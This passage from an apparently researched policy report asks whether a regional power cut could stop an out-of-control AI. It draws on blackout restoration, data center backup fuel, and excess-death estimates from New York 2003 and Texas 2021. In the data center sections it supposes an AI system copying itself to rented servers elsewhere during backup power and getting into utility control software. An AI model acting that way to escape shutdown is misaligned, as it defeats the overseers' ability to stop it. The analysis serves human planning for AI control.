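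| Detroit area | Nearly the whole service area | Some suburbs by 5 a.m. Friday, much of the city that afternoon, some customers later |
| Ohio | 1.4 million customers | All but scattered outages around Cleveland by Friday evening |
| New Jersey | 1 million homes and businesses | All but 5,000 by Friday |

The last places to regain power, all in the United States, waited four days. This was mainly because utilities were short of working power plants, not because of damage to the lines, which the relays had protected. On Friday morning New York's load rose faster than its plants could restart, and at 9:33 the grid operator had utilities disconnect 300 MW of customers again. Cleveland had rolling blackouts for the same reason, and McShane (2003) wrote in *Day 2* that water there "moved at a trickle."

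Ontario's shortage lasted longest. Even with its lines back in service, the province was under a state of emergency for nine days. Its government asked everyone to halve their electricity use, and at the peak hour on August 19 people and businesses used up to 4,000 MW less than usual. Utilities rotated outages on the first full day, cutting off the Toronto transit system and some water and sewage plants, but exempted these services after realizing how much people depended on them.

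The Michigan Public Service Commission, the state's utility regulator, documented several problems that slowed the restart there. The blackout caused a refinery near Detroit to release hydrocarbons, and the evacuation blocked access to a power plant until Friday. Crews had trouble finding fuel for their vehicles. When Consumers Energy tried to restart a large coal unit on Thursday evening, water slammed through its pipes and broke their supports. At 10:30 that night, one of three lines feeding an area the company had just restored tripped, the other two overloaded, and as many as 70,100 customers lost power a second time.

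### Reactors that need outside power

When a nuclear reactor shuts down, control rods stop the chain reaction within seconds, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps decaying and gives off significant heat for weeks. Pumps have to carry that heat away, or the fuel will eventually overheat and release radioactive material. The pumps normally run on power from the grid, with diesel generators as a backup.

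During the 2003 blackout, nine American reactors shut down automatically within about a minute. Eight of them switched to backup diesel generators, as did Davis-Besse in Ohio, which was already shut down. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, outside power returned to the nine sites on diesel power after 2 to 14 hours, or about 7 on average. All the reactors stayed in a safe condition.

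Some other equipment did less well. At the Fermi 2 plant near Detroit, the used fuel pool went without cooling for about 26 hours, and its water reached 130°F. Staff couldn't start a backup turbine there from the control room, but they started it at the turbine itself. At Indian Point, north of New York City, the diesel generators for both emergency support centers failed. Canada's nuclear regulator couldn't immediately open its emergency center because the building had no power.

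Nuclear reactors can't help with a black start because they need a stable outside power supply before they can start. They also return late, because their operators have to restart pumps, refill tanks, test safety systems and explain the shutdown. After a sudden stop, some products of the nuclear reaction build up and absorb the neutrons the reactor needs, which can delay a restart for a day or more. The nine American reactors resumed generating between August 17 and August 22.

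Ontario had an advantage in restarting its grid because four of its eleven running reactors disconnected from the grid but kept running at reduced power. Operators reconnected those four within about six hours. The other seven shut down and took between three and eleven days to reconnect.

A government that wanted to disconnect a region with reactors should keep at least one live line to each nuclear site from outside the region. That line could supply only the plant's own equipment, so it wouldn't weaken the cut. Operators could also shut the reactors down gradually beforehand. If every line were dead, the pumps would depend on diesel generators and fuel deliveries for as long as the blackout lasted. American regulators treat even a short loss of outside power as a possible first step toward an accident, and the risk grows the longer the loss lasts. After plants lost outside power for hours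 in 2003, refilling diesel tanks was among the jobs they had to finish.

### Would an orderly cut restart faster?

A planned cut would avoid several of the delays of 2003. In a normal shutdown, operators first reduce a plant's steam flow gradually while other plants take over its load. In an emergency shutdown, pressure can rise suddenly and burst safety discs, which crews must replace before the plant can run again. During the 2003 blackout, some operators in western New York manually disconnected unstable units from the grid, and NYISO credits this with returning several of those units to service quickly.

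Advance warning would also help, because utilities could fill fuel tanks, send crews to substations and open breakers in a sensible order. They would also know why the power was off. In 2003, Ontario and Michigan didn't reconnect their grids until August 17 because nobody was yet sure what had gone wrong.

But even with preparation, a dead high-voltage network would need a black start. The returning load would still surge, and after several days the batteries would be flat and the boilers cold. A cold boiler takes longer to restart than one that stopped an hour ago.

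A live grid next door would help most. Restoration in 2003 was easier than a start from nothing, because western New York never went dark and Detroit could draw on several live connections to its neighbors. Ontario's review noted that a lack of black start plants hadn't been a problem. A neighboring grid of 60 GW can pick up a 100 MW block of load with little disturbance, so operators can skip most of the small early steps. Texas would get much less of this help, because its connections to other grids are small.

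Utilities could avoid the need for a black start by opening the feeders and the breakers of large customers while leaving the high-voltage network energized from outside. Substation batteries would stay charged, and reactors would keep their outside power supply. Utilities could then restore the region in blocks, much as they do after ordinary load shedding, though with bigger surges. The high-voltage lines are therefore probably the wrong place to cut, even though opening them takes fewer orders.

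In an AI emergency, data centers connected directly to the high-voltage network would keep their supply under this approach unless someone opened each site's own breaker, so the utility would need a complete list of these sites. If the AI system had got into the utilities' control software, crews might not trust remote switching and would then have to reconnect everything by hand, as they did in parts of Ontario.

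### How ready utilities are

In their 2018 review, FERC and NERC concluded that the utilities they examined could restart their grids. Most had at least two black start units for each island they planned to build, but one utility had only one per island. Texas nearly needed its black start plants in February 2021, when some of them had already failed.

That near miss led to a further study in 2023, which focused mainly on fuel. Many black start plants burn gas, which may stop flowing in a blackout. According to FERC, the study advised grid operators to check each plant's fuel arrangements for single points of failure and to plan restoration with the gas industry. It also recommended giving priority for gas to black start plants and those that start next. These recommendations are voluntary, Utility Dive noted.

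Progress on them looks slow. NYSRC's *Worksheet for RRS Response to Black Start Study Recommendations* (2026), a March draft from the council that sets New York's reliability rules, asks the council's members to respond to recommendations that appear to come from the same study. One recommendation is for electricity and gas experts to work out how a wide blackout would affect the gas system and how that would slow the restart. A government would want to know this before deciding to disconnect a region.

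It is harder to tell from public documents whether utilities have enough trained people. Ontario's grid operator, the IESO, runs emergency simulations every year, according to its *Looking Back at Blackout 2003*. Before 2003, the exercises alternated yearly between the east and west of the province, so August 14 was the first time nearly all 85 organizations in the restoration plan had to work together. Some sites did not have staff on duty around the clock to operate breakers. New York's grid staff had also trained regularly but still had to improvise much of their communication with neighboring grids that night.

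## What data centers do when the grid fails

Cutting off a region's grid power can stop an AI system only if its computers lose power too. In recent grid failures, most large data centers switched to backup power and kept running. How long backup power lasts depends mainly on fuel, and plans for a growing number of AI sites include their own gas plants.

### Batteries, generators and fuel

When the grid fails, batteries power the servers until diesel generators start. *SPARC* (Shreedhar, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2026), a study of how Europe's internet exchanges depend on the grid, reports that the batteries last 5 to 10 minutes, or 15 at most. Some sites instead use a flywheel, which supplies power for 10 to 30 seconds.

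After that, the fuel in the tanks limits how long a site can run. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, requires enough fuel for 12 hours at the site's full design load. Its higher tiers require more spare equipment but no more fuel. Microsoft reports storing up to 48 hours' worth, and BeBeez (2025) gives 24 to 48 hours as typical. At half its design load, a site can run roughly twice as long on the same fuel.

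Many operators have contracts for refueling during an outage, but if generators burn a quarter of a liter of diesel per kilowatt-hour, a 100 MW site needs 600,000 liters a day, or 20 tanker trucks of 30,000 liters each. All 2 GW of data centers in the example region would need 400 truckloads a day. Occam Edge's *Dark Gigawatts* notes that manufacturers rate standby generators for limited hours of backup, so running them for weeks would probably cause more breakdowns.

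### Three mass transfers in Virginia

Data centers in Virginia have disconnected from the grid simultaneously at least three times since 2024. On the evening of July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester on a 230,000-volt line failed. Automatic equipment repeatedly switched the line back on, which caused six faults in 82 seconds. Each lasted less than a tenth of a second, but nearby voltage fell to between 25 and 40 percent of normal.

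Data centers drawing about 1,500 MW moved to backup power. NERC found that their own controls had disconnected them, not the utility's equipment. Some of these controls count voltage disturbances. They typically switch the site to backup after three within a minute and keep it there until someone reconnects it by hand. About 1,260 MW of load dropped off the grid at the third voltage dip and stayed off for hours.

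On February 17, 2025, a fault on another high-voltage line had a similar result, again involving about 1,500 MW. The blog MishTalk, quoting a press report, puts the number of data centers involved at roughly 40, compared with about 70 the previous July.

The third transfer, on July 22, 2026, took about 3,800 MW off the grid. According to PJM, it happened in two waves. Data centers drawing 2,970 MW disconnected when a line failed at 7:56 a.m. The loss of that load raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. PJM's total load fell by almost 4 percent. Spotlight PA (2026) cites a Reuters report that the voltage disturbances reached Chicago.

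The two recent events that Colgan and colleagues cite as evidence of backup power's strength are probably those of July 2024 and July 2026. Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, by an Amazon engineer who works on data center power systems, describes the switch to backup power from inside a data center. The batteries take over, the generators get a signal to start, and the site "keeps computing without dropping a transaction."

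These events show that many large sites can leave the grid within moments and run without it for hours. They are weak evidence of how long sites could last in a wider blackout, because the surrounding grid stayed live and fuel trucks could still reach them. The load figures also can't show how many servers crashed, since a site's load disappears from the grid whether or not its switch to backup power succeeds.

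### Spain and Portugal in April 2025

The Iberian blackout of April 28, 2025 was a harder test for data centers. The grid was down for 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to Shreedhar and colleagues. Portugal had 41 data centers at the time, and Spain had about 156.

Most of the operators that spoke to the trade publication DCD that week reported no trouble during the blackout. BeBeez's reprint of the DCD article, *How did Iberian operators fare in the great power cut?* (2025), lists Equinix, Iron Mountain, Data4, Nabiax and Start Campus among them. This evidence is somewhat weak because the companies had a commercial reason to report success, and those with failures may have stayed quiet.

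However, independent measurements support most of it. Hohlfeld's *When the Lights Went Out* describes a study of four large internet exchanges, where networks pass traffic to one another. Traffic fell by 33 to 70 percent within minutes, to about its usual nighttime level, as millions of people lost their connections. The main routers and data centers kept working. Traffic only passing through the region held up especially well, according to the research center emergenCITY. An AI system in a data center with working generators could therefore have kept both its power and its connection to the rest of the world.

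One major data center lost power in part of its building when its diesel generators began to fail hours into the blackout. This partial failure disrupted global internet routing more than the blackout of two countries did. Hohlfeld doesn't explain why the generators failed.

*Portugal and Spain blackout and its recovery* (Beck Peccoz, 2025), a talk on behalf of the Spanish internet exchange ESpanix, says that the main data centers stayed up with "one notable exception" but that small ones went dark over time. Filling stations had no power and traffic jams blocked the roads, so tanker trucks couldn't refill and generators ran out of fuel. Staff at a small Madrid data center drained fuel from employees' cars to run its only generator, and they had 20 minutes' worth left when the grid came back. A telecommunications company in Portugal had to ask the civil protection authorities for help refueling,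 according to Broadband Breakfast's *Iberian Blackout Highlights Gaps in Telecom Network Resiliency*.

The blackout ended at about the time larger sites would have started to run short of fuel. Shreedhar and colleagues calculate that a Spanish data center with only the required 12 hours of fuel would have shut down four hours before grid power returned, unless it was refueled. The good results therefore depended partly on larger tanks, lighter loads and successful fuel deliveries. A second day without power might have caused many more failures.

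### AI sites with their own power plants

Diesel tanks matter less at a site with its own gas plant. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, counts 59 American data centers that plan to generate their own power. Their combined capacity is about 90 GW, more than a quarter of all planned data center capacity in the country, and developers announced about 82 GW of it after the start of 2025. By October 2026, developers had announced more than 100 gas plants at data centers, according to an MIT Technology Review report summarized in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Developers choose on-site power mainly because a grid connection can take as long as a decade.

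SemiAnalysis (2026) reports that Microsoft signed contracts for more than 5 GW of on-site power in 2026, and that Google is installing 930 MW of gas turbines at a campus with no grid connection.

Most of this is still planned, and not all of it will be a site's main supply. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count of only 12 projects, with 10.6 GW of announced capacity, that would rely mainly on their own power. Some are in trouble. In July 2026, a New Mexico official rejected a gas pipeline for a 2.5 GW Oracle campus. That same month, a small off-grid data center in Virginia lost its main power source when its turbines stopped for 24 hours, but it kept running on diesel generators.

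A data center that runs on gas-fired power can keep running as long as gas arrives. Cutting a region's power might also stop the gas, as it did in parts of Texas, but officials couldn't count on that.

Some AI sites have less backup power than an ordinary data center. Microsoft chose a location with very reliable grid power for its Fairwater site near Atlanta and did without generators and backup batteries for the AI chips, according to its *Infinite scale* (2025). Cutting the grid supply there should stop the chips at once. Microsoft expects 99.99 percent availability, which allows about 53 minutes of outage a year. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* estimates that the site has 636 MW of computing equipment, equivalent to about 769,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

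Epoch AI thinks Fairwater Atlanta likely trains models for OpenAI, and training can resume from a saved copy after an interruption. Sites that run finished models for users probably have more backup power, because they lose business as soon as they stop. An out-of-control system is also more likely to be running at those sites.

### Who would lose power first

In a regional disconnection, homes would lose power immediately. Hospitals would switch to generators and soon need the same diesel as the data centers. During the blackout in Spain, mobile data lasted about two hours and calls lasted about four, according to Beck Peccoz, while the main data centers ran through the night.

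A simple model of the example region shows how long the gap could last. Suppose that 0.3 GW of the 2 GW of data centers has no backup, 0.5 GW has its own gas plants, and 1.2 GW has diesel generators that run out of fuel at a steady rate between hours 12 and 48. These shares are invented, and the model assumes that no fuel arrives, no generator breaks down and the gas supply continues.

| Time after the cut | Data center load still running | Electricity other customers have gone without |
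|---|---|---|
| A few minutes | 1.7 GW | Almost none yet |
| 12 hours | 1.7 GW | 120 GWh |
| 24 hours | 1.3 GW | 240 GWh |
| 36 hours | 0.9 GW | 360 GWh |
| 48 hours | 0.5 GW | 480 GWh |

After a full day, about two-thirds of the computing is still running. A regional cut would therefore probably fail Vermeer's test for at least the first day, because it would disable the people responding to the AI system more than the system itself. The cut would be more effective if data centers had smaller fuel tanks or more sites were like Fairwater, and less effective if fuel trucks got through.

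### What would have to accompany the cut

The most direct way to supplement a regional power cut would be to order data center operators to leave their generators off. But an operator willing to obey that order would probably also obey an order to shut down the computers, which would make the regional power cut unnecessary.

If operators refused, the authorities could stop fuel trucks at the gates and close the valves on the pipelines that supply on-site gas plants. Stopping all diesel deliveries to the region would be simpler but would also shut down hospitals and waterworks, so police would have to let some trucks through and turn others back. The data centers would still run until their tanks were empty, unless officials sent people into the buildings to switch off the generators.

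All of these measures except a general fuel ban require a list of sites, and a good list would make the regional cut unnecessary.

The strongest argument for a regional cut is therefore that it could reach computers that aren't on any list. The data centers that shut down in Spain were small, and a computer in an ordinary office usually has no generator. A cut might shut some of these down within hours, but a small site with a good generator would keep running.

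Computing outside the region would continue. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes linking data centers in different states because training the largest models now takes several sites. Blacking out Georgia might interrupt a training run shared between the sites, but a copy of a finished model could keep running in Wisconsin or abroad. An AI system with access to rented servers elsewhere could also copy itself to them during the hours of backup power.

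### The danger to the surrounding grid

Data centers can also make a planned cut harder to control. As utilities disconnected the first blocks of customers, the voltage would tend to rise, and in July 2026 high voltage caused more than 1,000 MW of data centers to disconnect. The example region's 2 GW of data centers might leave the grid all at once and keep running on backup power. The grid's frequency would then jump because operators would not yet have reduced generation to match.

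Data centers can also cause trouble when they reconnect. NERC warns that operators have to control how quickly large loads return, just as they control how quickly power plants raise their output. Some data centers reconnect automatically moments after the voltage recovers, while others wait for staff to switch them back, so operators would need to agree with each site on the order of reconnection before restoring the region.

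These mass disconnections are becoming a regular problem. According to Power Magazine, NERC counted two of more than 1,000 MW in 2025 and many smaller ones. Texas rules that took effect on August 1, 2026 require large loads to stay connected through brief disturbances. FERC has ordered NERC to file its first reliability standards for data centers and similar loads by December 31, but PJM doesn't expect national requirements for staying connected until 2027. Such rules would make a planned cut easier to manage, but they wouldn't shorten the time a data center can run after its grid supply stops.

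## How many people die in a power cut

While data centers ran on their generators, most homes in a disconnected region would have no power, and some people in them would die. The number of deaths would depend on the weather, the length of the cut and the health of the population. Estimates also depend on the counting method. For New York City in the 2003 blackout, one method gives 6 deaths and another gives about 90.

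### Two ways to count

Officials usually count deaths one at a time. A doctor, coroner or medical examiner decides what caused each death, and the health department adds up those linked to the event. This count gives names and causes, but it misses a death if the person signing the certificate doesn't know about the power cut or doesn't think it contributed.

BuzzFeed News found several deaths that officials had not attributed to the Texas outages of February 2021. An 80-year-old man drove to his dialysis appointment and found the clinic closed because it had no power. His home had no power either, and he couldn't get warm. He died early the next morning. His death certificate gives cardiovascular disease as the cause. The county's chief medical examiner said his office would have counted the death if the family had told investigators what had happened. In Galveston County, an 89-year-old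 woman died after her oxygen supply had been off for about 18 hours. The medical examiner reclassified her death only after a reporter called. Only about a dozen of the 254 counties in Texas have a medical examiner's office. In the others, elected officials who need no medical training confirm the cause of death.

The alternative is to estimate excess deaths, the number of deaths from all causes above what statisticians would expect for that place and season. This method doesn't rely on anyone's judgment about individual deaths, so it includes fatal heart attacks that nobody connected to the blackout. It can't identify which deaths the blackout caused, but Lumley (2012), in *Counting deaths from power outages*, points out that the people behind these statistical deaths are as real as those whose deaths were officially recognized.

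An excess-death estimate includes the effects of anything else unusual that happened at the same time, such as an epidemic, and can miss a small toll in a large population. BuzzFeed News (2021) tested a model of deaths in Texas on Hurricane Harvey, which killed just over 100 people in the state in 2017, and found no clear excess.

### New York City in August 2003

The best-known study of deaths in a blackout is by Anderson and Bell, in *Lights Out*. They analyzed daily deaths in New York City from 1987 to 2005, a period of nearly 7,000 days, of which August 14 and 15, 2003 were the blackout days. They modeled the daily number of deaths with a Poisson distribution, a standard choice for counts, and allowed for overdispersion, which means that real counts vary more than a pure Poisson distribution predicts. In simplified form, the model is:

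log(expected deaths) = trend and season + day of the week + weather + *βB*

Here *B* is 1 on the blackout days and 0 on all others, so the blackout multiplies expected deaths by *e* to the power of *β*. Because the model accounts for the weather, *β* should reflect the loss of power rather than the August heat.

About 90 more people died than usual during the 2003 New York City blackout, an increase of 28 percent. Accidental deaths rose by 122 percent (95 percent confidence interval of 28 to 287 percent), and deaths from disease and other non-accidental causes rose by 25 percent (12 to 41 percent). The city's health department had attributed only six deaths to the blackout, most of them from carbon monoxide poisoning, according to Fox News' *Spike in deaths blamed on 2003 NYC power outage*.

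Accidental deaths rose by the larger percentage but account for only 12 of the 90 deaths, because few people die in accidents on an ordinary day. Another 38 people died of cardiovascular disease, 3 of respiratory disease and 37 of other conditions.

Anderson and Bell found that the risk of death stayed slightly elevated for the rest of August. If the blackout had only hastened deaths that would have happened within days anyway, the city would have had fewer deaths than normal soon afterward.

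Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, criticize this type of model because it has little statistical power with so few blackout days, and because converting the association into a number of deaths assumes that the blackout caused them. They prefer to train a model on ordinary days, test it on deaths left out of the training data, and then compare its prediction for the blackout with the deaths that occurred. This shows how wrong the model tends to be, but it doesn't rule out other causes.

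Shao Lin, an epidemiologist at the New York State Department of Health, and her colleagues used a simpler method, comparing the two blackout days with normal summer days and with days that were just as hot. Deaths and respiratory hospital admissions rose more than on the equally hot days, so heat alone doesn't explain the increases. They report two- to eightfold increases. These figures probably apply to particular groups or causes, because a doubling of all deaths would be hard to reconcile with Anderson and Bell's 28 percent. The most striking increases were among elderly people, women and patients with chronic bronchitis.

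Lin's team found no significant rise in hospital admissions for heart disease, although heart disease accounted for the largest share of excess deaths in the other study. BuzzFeed News found a similar pattern in Texas, where deaths from heart disease jumped but related emergency room visits didn't clearly rise. Many of these people probably died at home because nobody called for help or because help came too late. Hospital records would therefore be a poor guide to the death toll while a blackout was still going on.

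### Texas in February 2021

The Texas health department's final count is 246 deaths, based on death certificates, surveillance forms and informal reports that it then verified. The department didn't divide the deaths between the storm and the power cuts, but the causes of death listed in Insurance Journal (2022) give some indication of the split.

| Cause | Deaths | Likely link to the loss of power |
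|---|---|---|
| Exposure to cold | 161 | Strong for people who died in unheated homes |
| Worsening of an existing illness | 25 | Strong where dialysis or oxygen stopped |
| Dangerous roads | 22 | Weak, since ice was the main hazard |
| Carbon monoxide poisoning | 19 | Strong |
| Fire | 10 | Mixed |
| Falls | 9 | Weak, since many people probably slipped on ice |

The death count took most of a year to reach this level. *Mortality Surveillance During Winter Storm Uri, United States* (Hanchey, Jiva and colleagues, 2023) reports that federal health researchers had found 91 deaths in Texas by March 2 by searching news reports and social media. The state's count was 151 in May and 210 in July.

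BuzzFeed News estimated excess deaths from weekly counts published by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). It used a model fitted to the long-term trend and seasonal pattern from 2015 to 2019 to predict deaths for each week of 2021. It then subtracted the predicted deaths and all deaths with COVID-19 as the underlying cause from the actual count, which left 702 excess deaths in the week ending February 20, with a range from 426 to 978. Even the low end is well above the official total. Ariel Karlinsky, a statistician who had advised on the analysis, later estimated 814 excess deaths with a similar method but called the number "very, very preliminary" (KUT, 2022).

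Unrecognized COVID-19 deaths may have inflated the estimate, which subtracts only recorded ones, because the state was coming out of a winter wave. But they are unlikely to explain a sudden jump in one week, because Karlinsky found that excess deaths and recorded COVID-19 deaths had moved together in the weeks before the storm.

HPPR's *Texas has an official death count from the 2021 blackout* (2022) reports that the state called the excess-death figure a statistical exercise and its own figure a count. That is true, but the count can still miss deaths caused by the blackout, because a death certificate may accurately record a heart attack and omit that the patient's breathing equipment had stopped.

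### Cold, power and water

The outage's share of the 702 deaths is harder to estimate. The main evidence is that BuzzFeed News found no comparable spike in deaths in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, Oklahoma and New Mexico, which the same storm hit but where outages were much less severe. Karlinsky infers that the outage probably caused most of the excess deaths in Texas.

The comparison supports the inference but doesn't isolate the effect of losing electricity. Texas also had widespread water outages, and the states may differ in their housing and in how used people are to the cold. There may be no correct way to divide the deaths between the cold and the outage, because someone who froze in an unheated house might have survived the same cold with heating, or the same outage in mild weather.

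Comparisons between places that lost power and places that kept it in the same disaster come closer to isolating the effect of power. Downer, Holland and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents*, followed 45,439 long-stay residents of 1,174 Texas nursing homes, 231 of which reported losing power or water. They compared weekly death rates in the four weeks before the storm with those from two to five weeks after it. Death rates fell in both groups of homes, mainly because of COVID-19 vaccines, but they fell by 0.28 percentage points in homes without outages and only 0.15 points in homes with them. That 0.13-point difference amounts to about 11 extra deaths a week among the 8,521 residents of the affected homes. None of these deaths would be in the estimate of 702, which covers only the week of the storm.

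Homes that lost both power and water did far worse, by 0.60 points, while homes that lost only power showed no significant difference. The homes reported their own outages and didn't say how long they lasted, so a brief interruption counts the same as a three-day one. The result is still worrying for a regional disconnection, because water pressure would fail in many places within a day or so of the power.

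Losing power raised the death rate in Florida nursing homes after Hurricane Irma. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* compares homes that lost power with homes that kept it. Deaths were roughly 25 percent higher in the first week and about 10 percent higher over 30 days in the homes that lost power. If deaths normally occur at a steady rate, those increases equal 1.75 and 3 days' worth of ordinary deaths, so the extra deaths continued after the first week, though more slowly.

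### How people die without electricity

Carbon monoxide is the most direct danger. People run generators, grills and cars in or near their homes for heat and light, and the fumes build up. Hanchey and colleagues report that more than 1,400 people in Texas needed treatment for carbon monoxide poisoning during the outages. Coroners can recognize carbon monoxide poisoning, which is probably why it accounts for most of the six deaths in New York's official count.

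Cold kills people through heart disease as well as hypothermia. In Texas, deaths from heart disease rose by more than 200 in the week of the outages, and deaths from diabetes also spiked. Hypothermia is difficult to confirm unless someone measures the patient's temperature before death. According to BuzzFeed News, a study of ten years of hypothermia deaths found underlying cardiovascular problems in 74 percent of the Houston cases. A medical examiner can therefore easily attribute a death to heart disease without recognizing that cold contributed to it.

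Medical equipment at home fails when its batteries run out. *Effects of the August 2003 blackout* (2005) reports that 65 people came to the emergency department of Montefiore Medical Center, one of New York's largest hospitals, because breathing equipment had failed, and that the hospital admitted 37 of them. There were no such visits in the weeks before and after. According to the NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health*, 7.6 percent of the city's households include someone who uses electric medical equipment. If the example region has 4 million households and the same share, about 300,000 of them would need another source of power or a place to go.

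During a blackout, ambulances have more calls to answer and take longer to reach patients. New York's emergency medical calls rose 58 percent, to more than 5,000 on each of the two days, and respiratory calls almost tripled. In the Houston area, hospitals running on emergency power and short of water were slow to admit patients, which tied up the ambulances that had brought them. Other Texas cities would normally have sent help, but they had the same problems.

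*Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents* reports that the 2003 blackout stopped the water pumps in buildings of more than six floors, as well as the elevators, so residents had to take the stairs or stay where they were. *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage*, a study of the Tokyo area, reports that rescuers freed people from about 800 elevators. Pharmacies and food shops closed, which is a serious problem for someone with diabetes or only a few pills left.

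There is less evidence on falls. Dark stairwells are a hazard, but the nine fatal falls in Texas happened during an ice storm, and the New York figures don't separate falls from other accidents.

### Studies of many outages

New York and Texas are extreme cases, but researchers have also studied whether ordinary outages kill people. Konstantinoudis and Riou report that deaths in New York rose by 2 to 6 percent over the one to three days after smaller outages between 2002 and 2014. Season seems to matter, since local outages in cold weather were clearly associated with deaths, but most of those in warm weather weren't. Deaths also rose in two local blackouts during heat waves, in July 1999 and July 2006, but not by enough to rule out chance.

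The broadest recent study, *The association between power outages and cardiovascular and respiratory hospitalizations*, published in *PLOS Medicine* in March 2026, measures hospital admissions rather than deaths. It uses the records of 23 million people on Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people, and covers outages across the country in 2018. Many of these outages affected only a few percent of a county's customers. After adjusting for wind, temperature and rain, the study found that emergency admissions rose with the size and length of the outage, and that no outage was short enough to be clearly harmless. This makes it less likely that the New York result was peculiar to one city on one hot day.

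Results elsewhere are mixed. Konstantinoudis and Riou report that deaths rose by about 11 percent in the three days after a typhoon cut power in the Tokyo area in 2019, but the Tokyo study of heat and ambulance transport found little effect on mortality. Spain had 167 excess deaths over three days following the April 2025 blackout, but the excess was no longer apparent over the full week.

Studies may underestimate the harm from outages because they lack good data on who lost power. *Assessing bias in measuring power outage exposure with simulations* notes that apparently only one American dataset on outages has been used for health research. Most studies have data on how many customers in an area lost power but not which ones, so they have to count people who kept their power as exposed, which tends to lower the measured harm.

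### Who is most at risk

Age is the most consistent risk factor. Of the 161 people whose deaths Texas attributed to cold, 125 were 60 or older. *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas*, a review, reports that people aged 65 to 74 had the largest increase in mortality in New York. But an early analysis by the Houston Chronicle, *Analysis reveals nearly 200 died in Texas cold storm and blackout* (2021), found that half of the victims whose age was known were under 65, and six were children.

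The evidence on income and race is less consistent. In the same analysis, 74 percent of the victims whose race or ethnicity was known were people of color, but people of color are also a majority of the state's population. New York neighborhoods where more households depend on medical equipment have higher poverty rates, and in some of these neighborhoods nearly 17 percent of households depend on it. But Lin's team found that wealthier New Yorkers were more likely to go to the hospital during the 2003 blackout, the opposite of the pattern on equally hot days, possibly because the blackout cut off the air conditioning that normally protects them.

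Even people who know they are at risk are often unprepared. In a New York survey, 70 percent of people living with someone who depends on electrical medical equipment had a working flashlight and three days' water and food, compared with 56 percent of other respondents, but these supplies can't power equipment such as a ventilator.

### An estimate for the example region

We can compare New York with Texas by dividing the excess deaths in each by the number of people affected, in millions, and by the average number of days those people went without power.

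New York had about 8 million people, and the last of them got power back after 29 hours. If everyone had been without power that long, 90 deaths would be a rate of about 9 per million people per day. Many neighborhoods had power again by early morning, so the true rate is probably higher. If the average outage lasted 20 hours, the rate would be between 13 and 14.

In Texas, more than two-thirds of about 29 million people lost power for an average of 42 hours, according to a University of Houston study that BuzzFeed News cites. That is about 34 million person-days without power, so 702 deaths give a rate of about 21 deaths per million person-days, with a range from 13 to 29. The load figures suggest a smaller total, because operators disconnected at most about 26 percent of the load over roughly 70 hours. For 29 million people, that would be about 22 million person-days and a rate of 32. Counting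 outages from ice damage to power lines would raise that total and lower the rate.

The table applies the main rates to the example region's 10 million people. It includes the official counts to show how much the method matters.

| Basis | Deaths per million people per day | One day without power | Three days without power |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 2003, official count of 6 | 0.6 | 6 | 20 |
| New York 2003, 90 excess deaths | 9 | 90 | 280 |
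| Texas 2021, official count of 246 | 7 | 70 | 220 |
| Texas 2021, 702 excess deaths | 21 | 210 | 620 |

A reasonable estimate is therefore 100 to 200 deaths in the first day and 300 to 600 over three days, with the higher figures for freezing weather. The statistical uncertainty is wide. Applying the ends of Anderson and Bell's intervals to their figure of 90 deaths gives very roughly 40 to 150, so the one-day estimate for the example region based on New York could be anywhere from 40 to 160.

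The Texas rate includes some deaths that the storm would have caused even with the power on, so it is too high for a cut in mild weather. Other differences make both rates too low for a regional disconnection. In Texas, help was often nearby because most of the load stayed on. New York's three-day figure is extrapolated from a blackout that lasted barely more than one day and ended before most tanks and batteries had run down.

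Officials deciding whether to continue the cut would also know about only a small share of the deaths. They might have reports of a dozen, mostly from carbon monoxide and fires, when the true number was already in the hundreds. They could ask for daily totals of all deaths, but registering deaths takes time and would probably take longer in a region without power.

Multiplying these rates by 20 or 30 days would not give a sound estimate for a longer cut, because several things would lower the daily rate over time. Some dangers are greatest at the start, when people get stuck in elevators and breathing machines stop. The frailest people may die early, leaving survivors who are at somewhat lower risk, and others can leave the region or find a shelter with a generator.

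Other dangers grow with time, as hospitals run out of fuel, patients run out of medicine, and people without clean water fall ill. The deaths in Texas nursing homes suggest that losing water as well as power can be much deadlier than losing power alone. Excess deaths can also continue after power returns, as they did in New York for the rest of August 2003. In Puerto Rico, they lasted for months after Hurricane Maria. Nobody can tell from a one-day blackout and a four-day freeze which of these effects would dominate by the second week.

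## What a power cut costs in money

Estimates of what the February 2021 outages cost Texas range from $4.3 billion to nearly $300 billion. As with the death estimates, much of the spread comes from differences in method. It also comes from differences in which costs are counted, since the higher figures include the costs of the winter storm as well as the outages.

### The value of lost load

The usual starting point is the value of lost load, an estimate of what one unit of undelivered electricity costs the customers who go without it. The formula is:

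cost of the outage = undelivered energy × value of lost load

If customers drawing 100 MW lose power for two hours, they go without 200 megawatt-hours (MWh). At $10,000 per MWh, the outage costs $2 million. That figure is far above the retail price of electricity, which is often between $100 and $200 per MWh, because it includes the damage an outage causes, such as a bakery's lost bread.

Economists have several ways to find the value, or to estimate the total cost without it.

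| Method | What it measures | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Customer surveys | What households would pay to avoid an outage, and what firms expect one to cost them | People may not act as they say, and few have experience of long outages |
| Spending on backup power | What customers actually pay for protection | People who want protection but can't afford it |
| Output per unit of electricity | The production that stops with the power | Most household losses, and production that firms make up later |
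| Models of the whole economy | Direct losses plus effects on suppliers and customers | Ways of coping that the modeler didn't include |
| Insurance claims | Losses that insurers pay for | Uninsured losses and those that policies exclude |
| Before-and-after comparisons | The change in output when outages occur | Other causes of the change, and losses that aren't output |

Texas has some of the most detailed recent estimates of what outages cost. For ERCOT's *Value of Lost Load Study Final Report* (2024), the consultancy Brattle surveyed 2,991 households and 1,711 businesses about outages on a weekday afternoon and at other times. The table gives rounded results, in dollars per MWh, for a weekday afternoon outage without warning.

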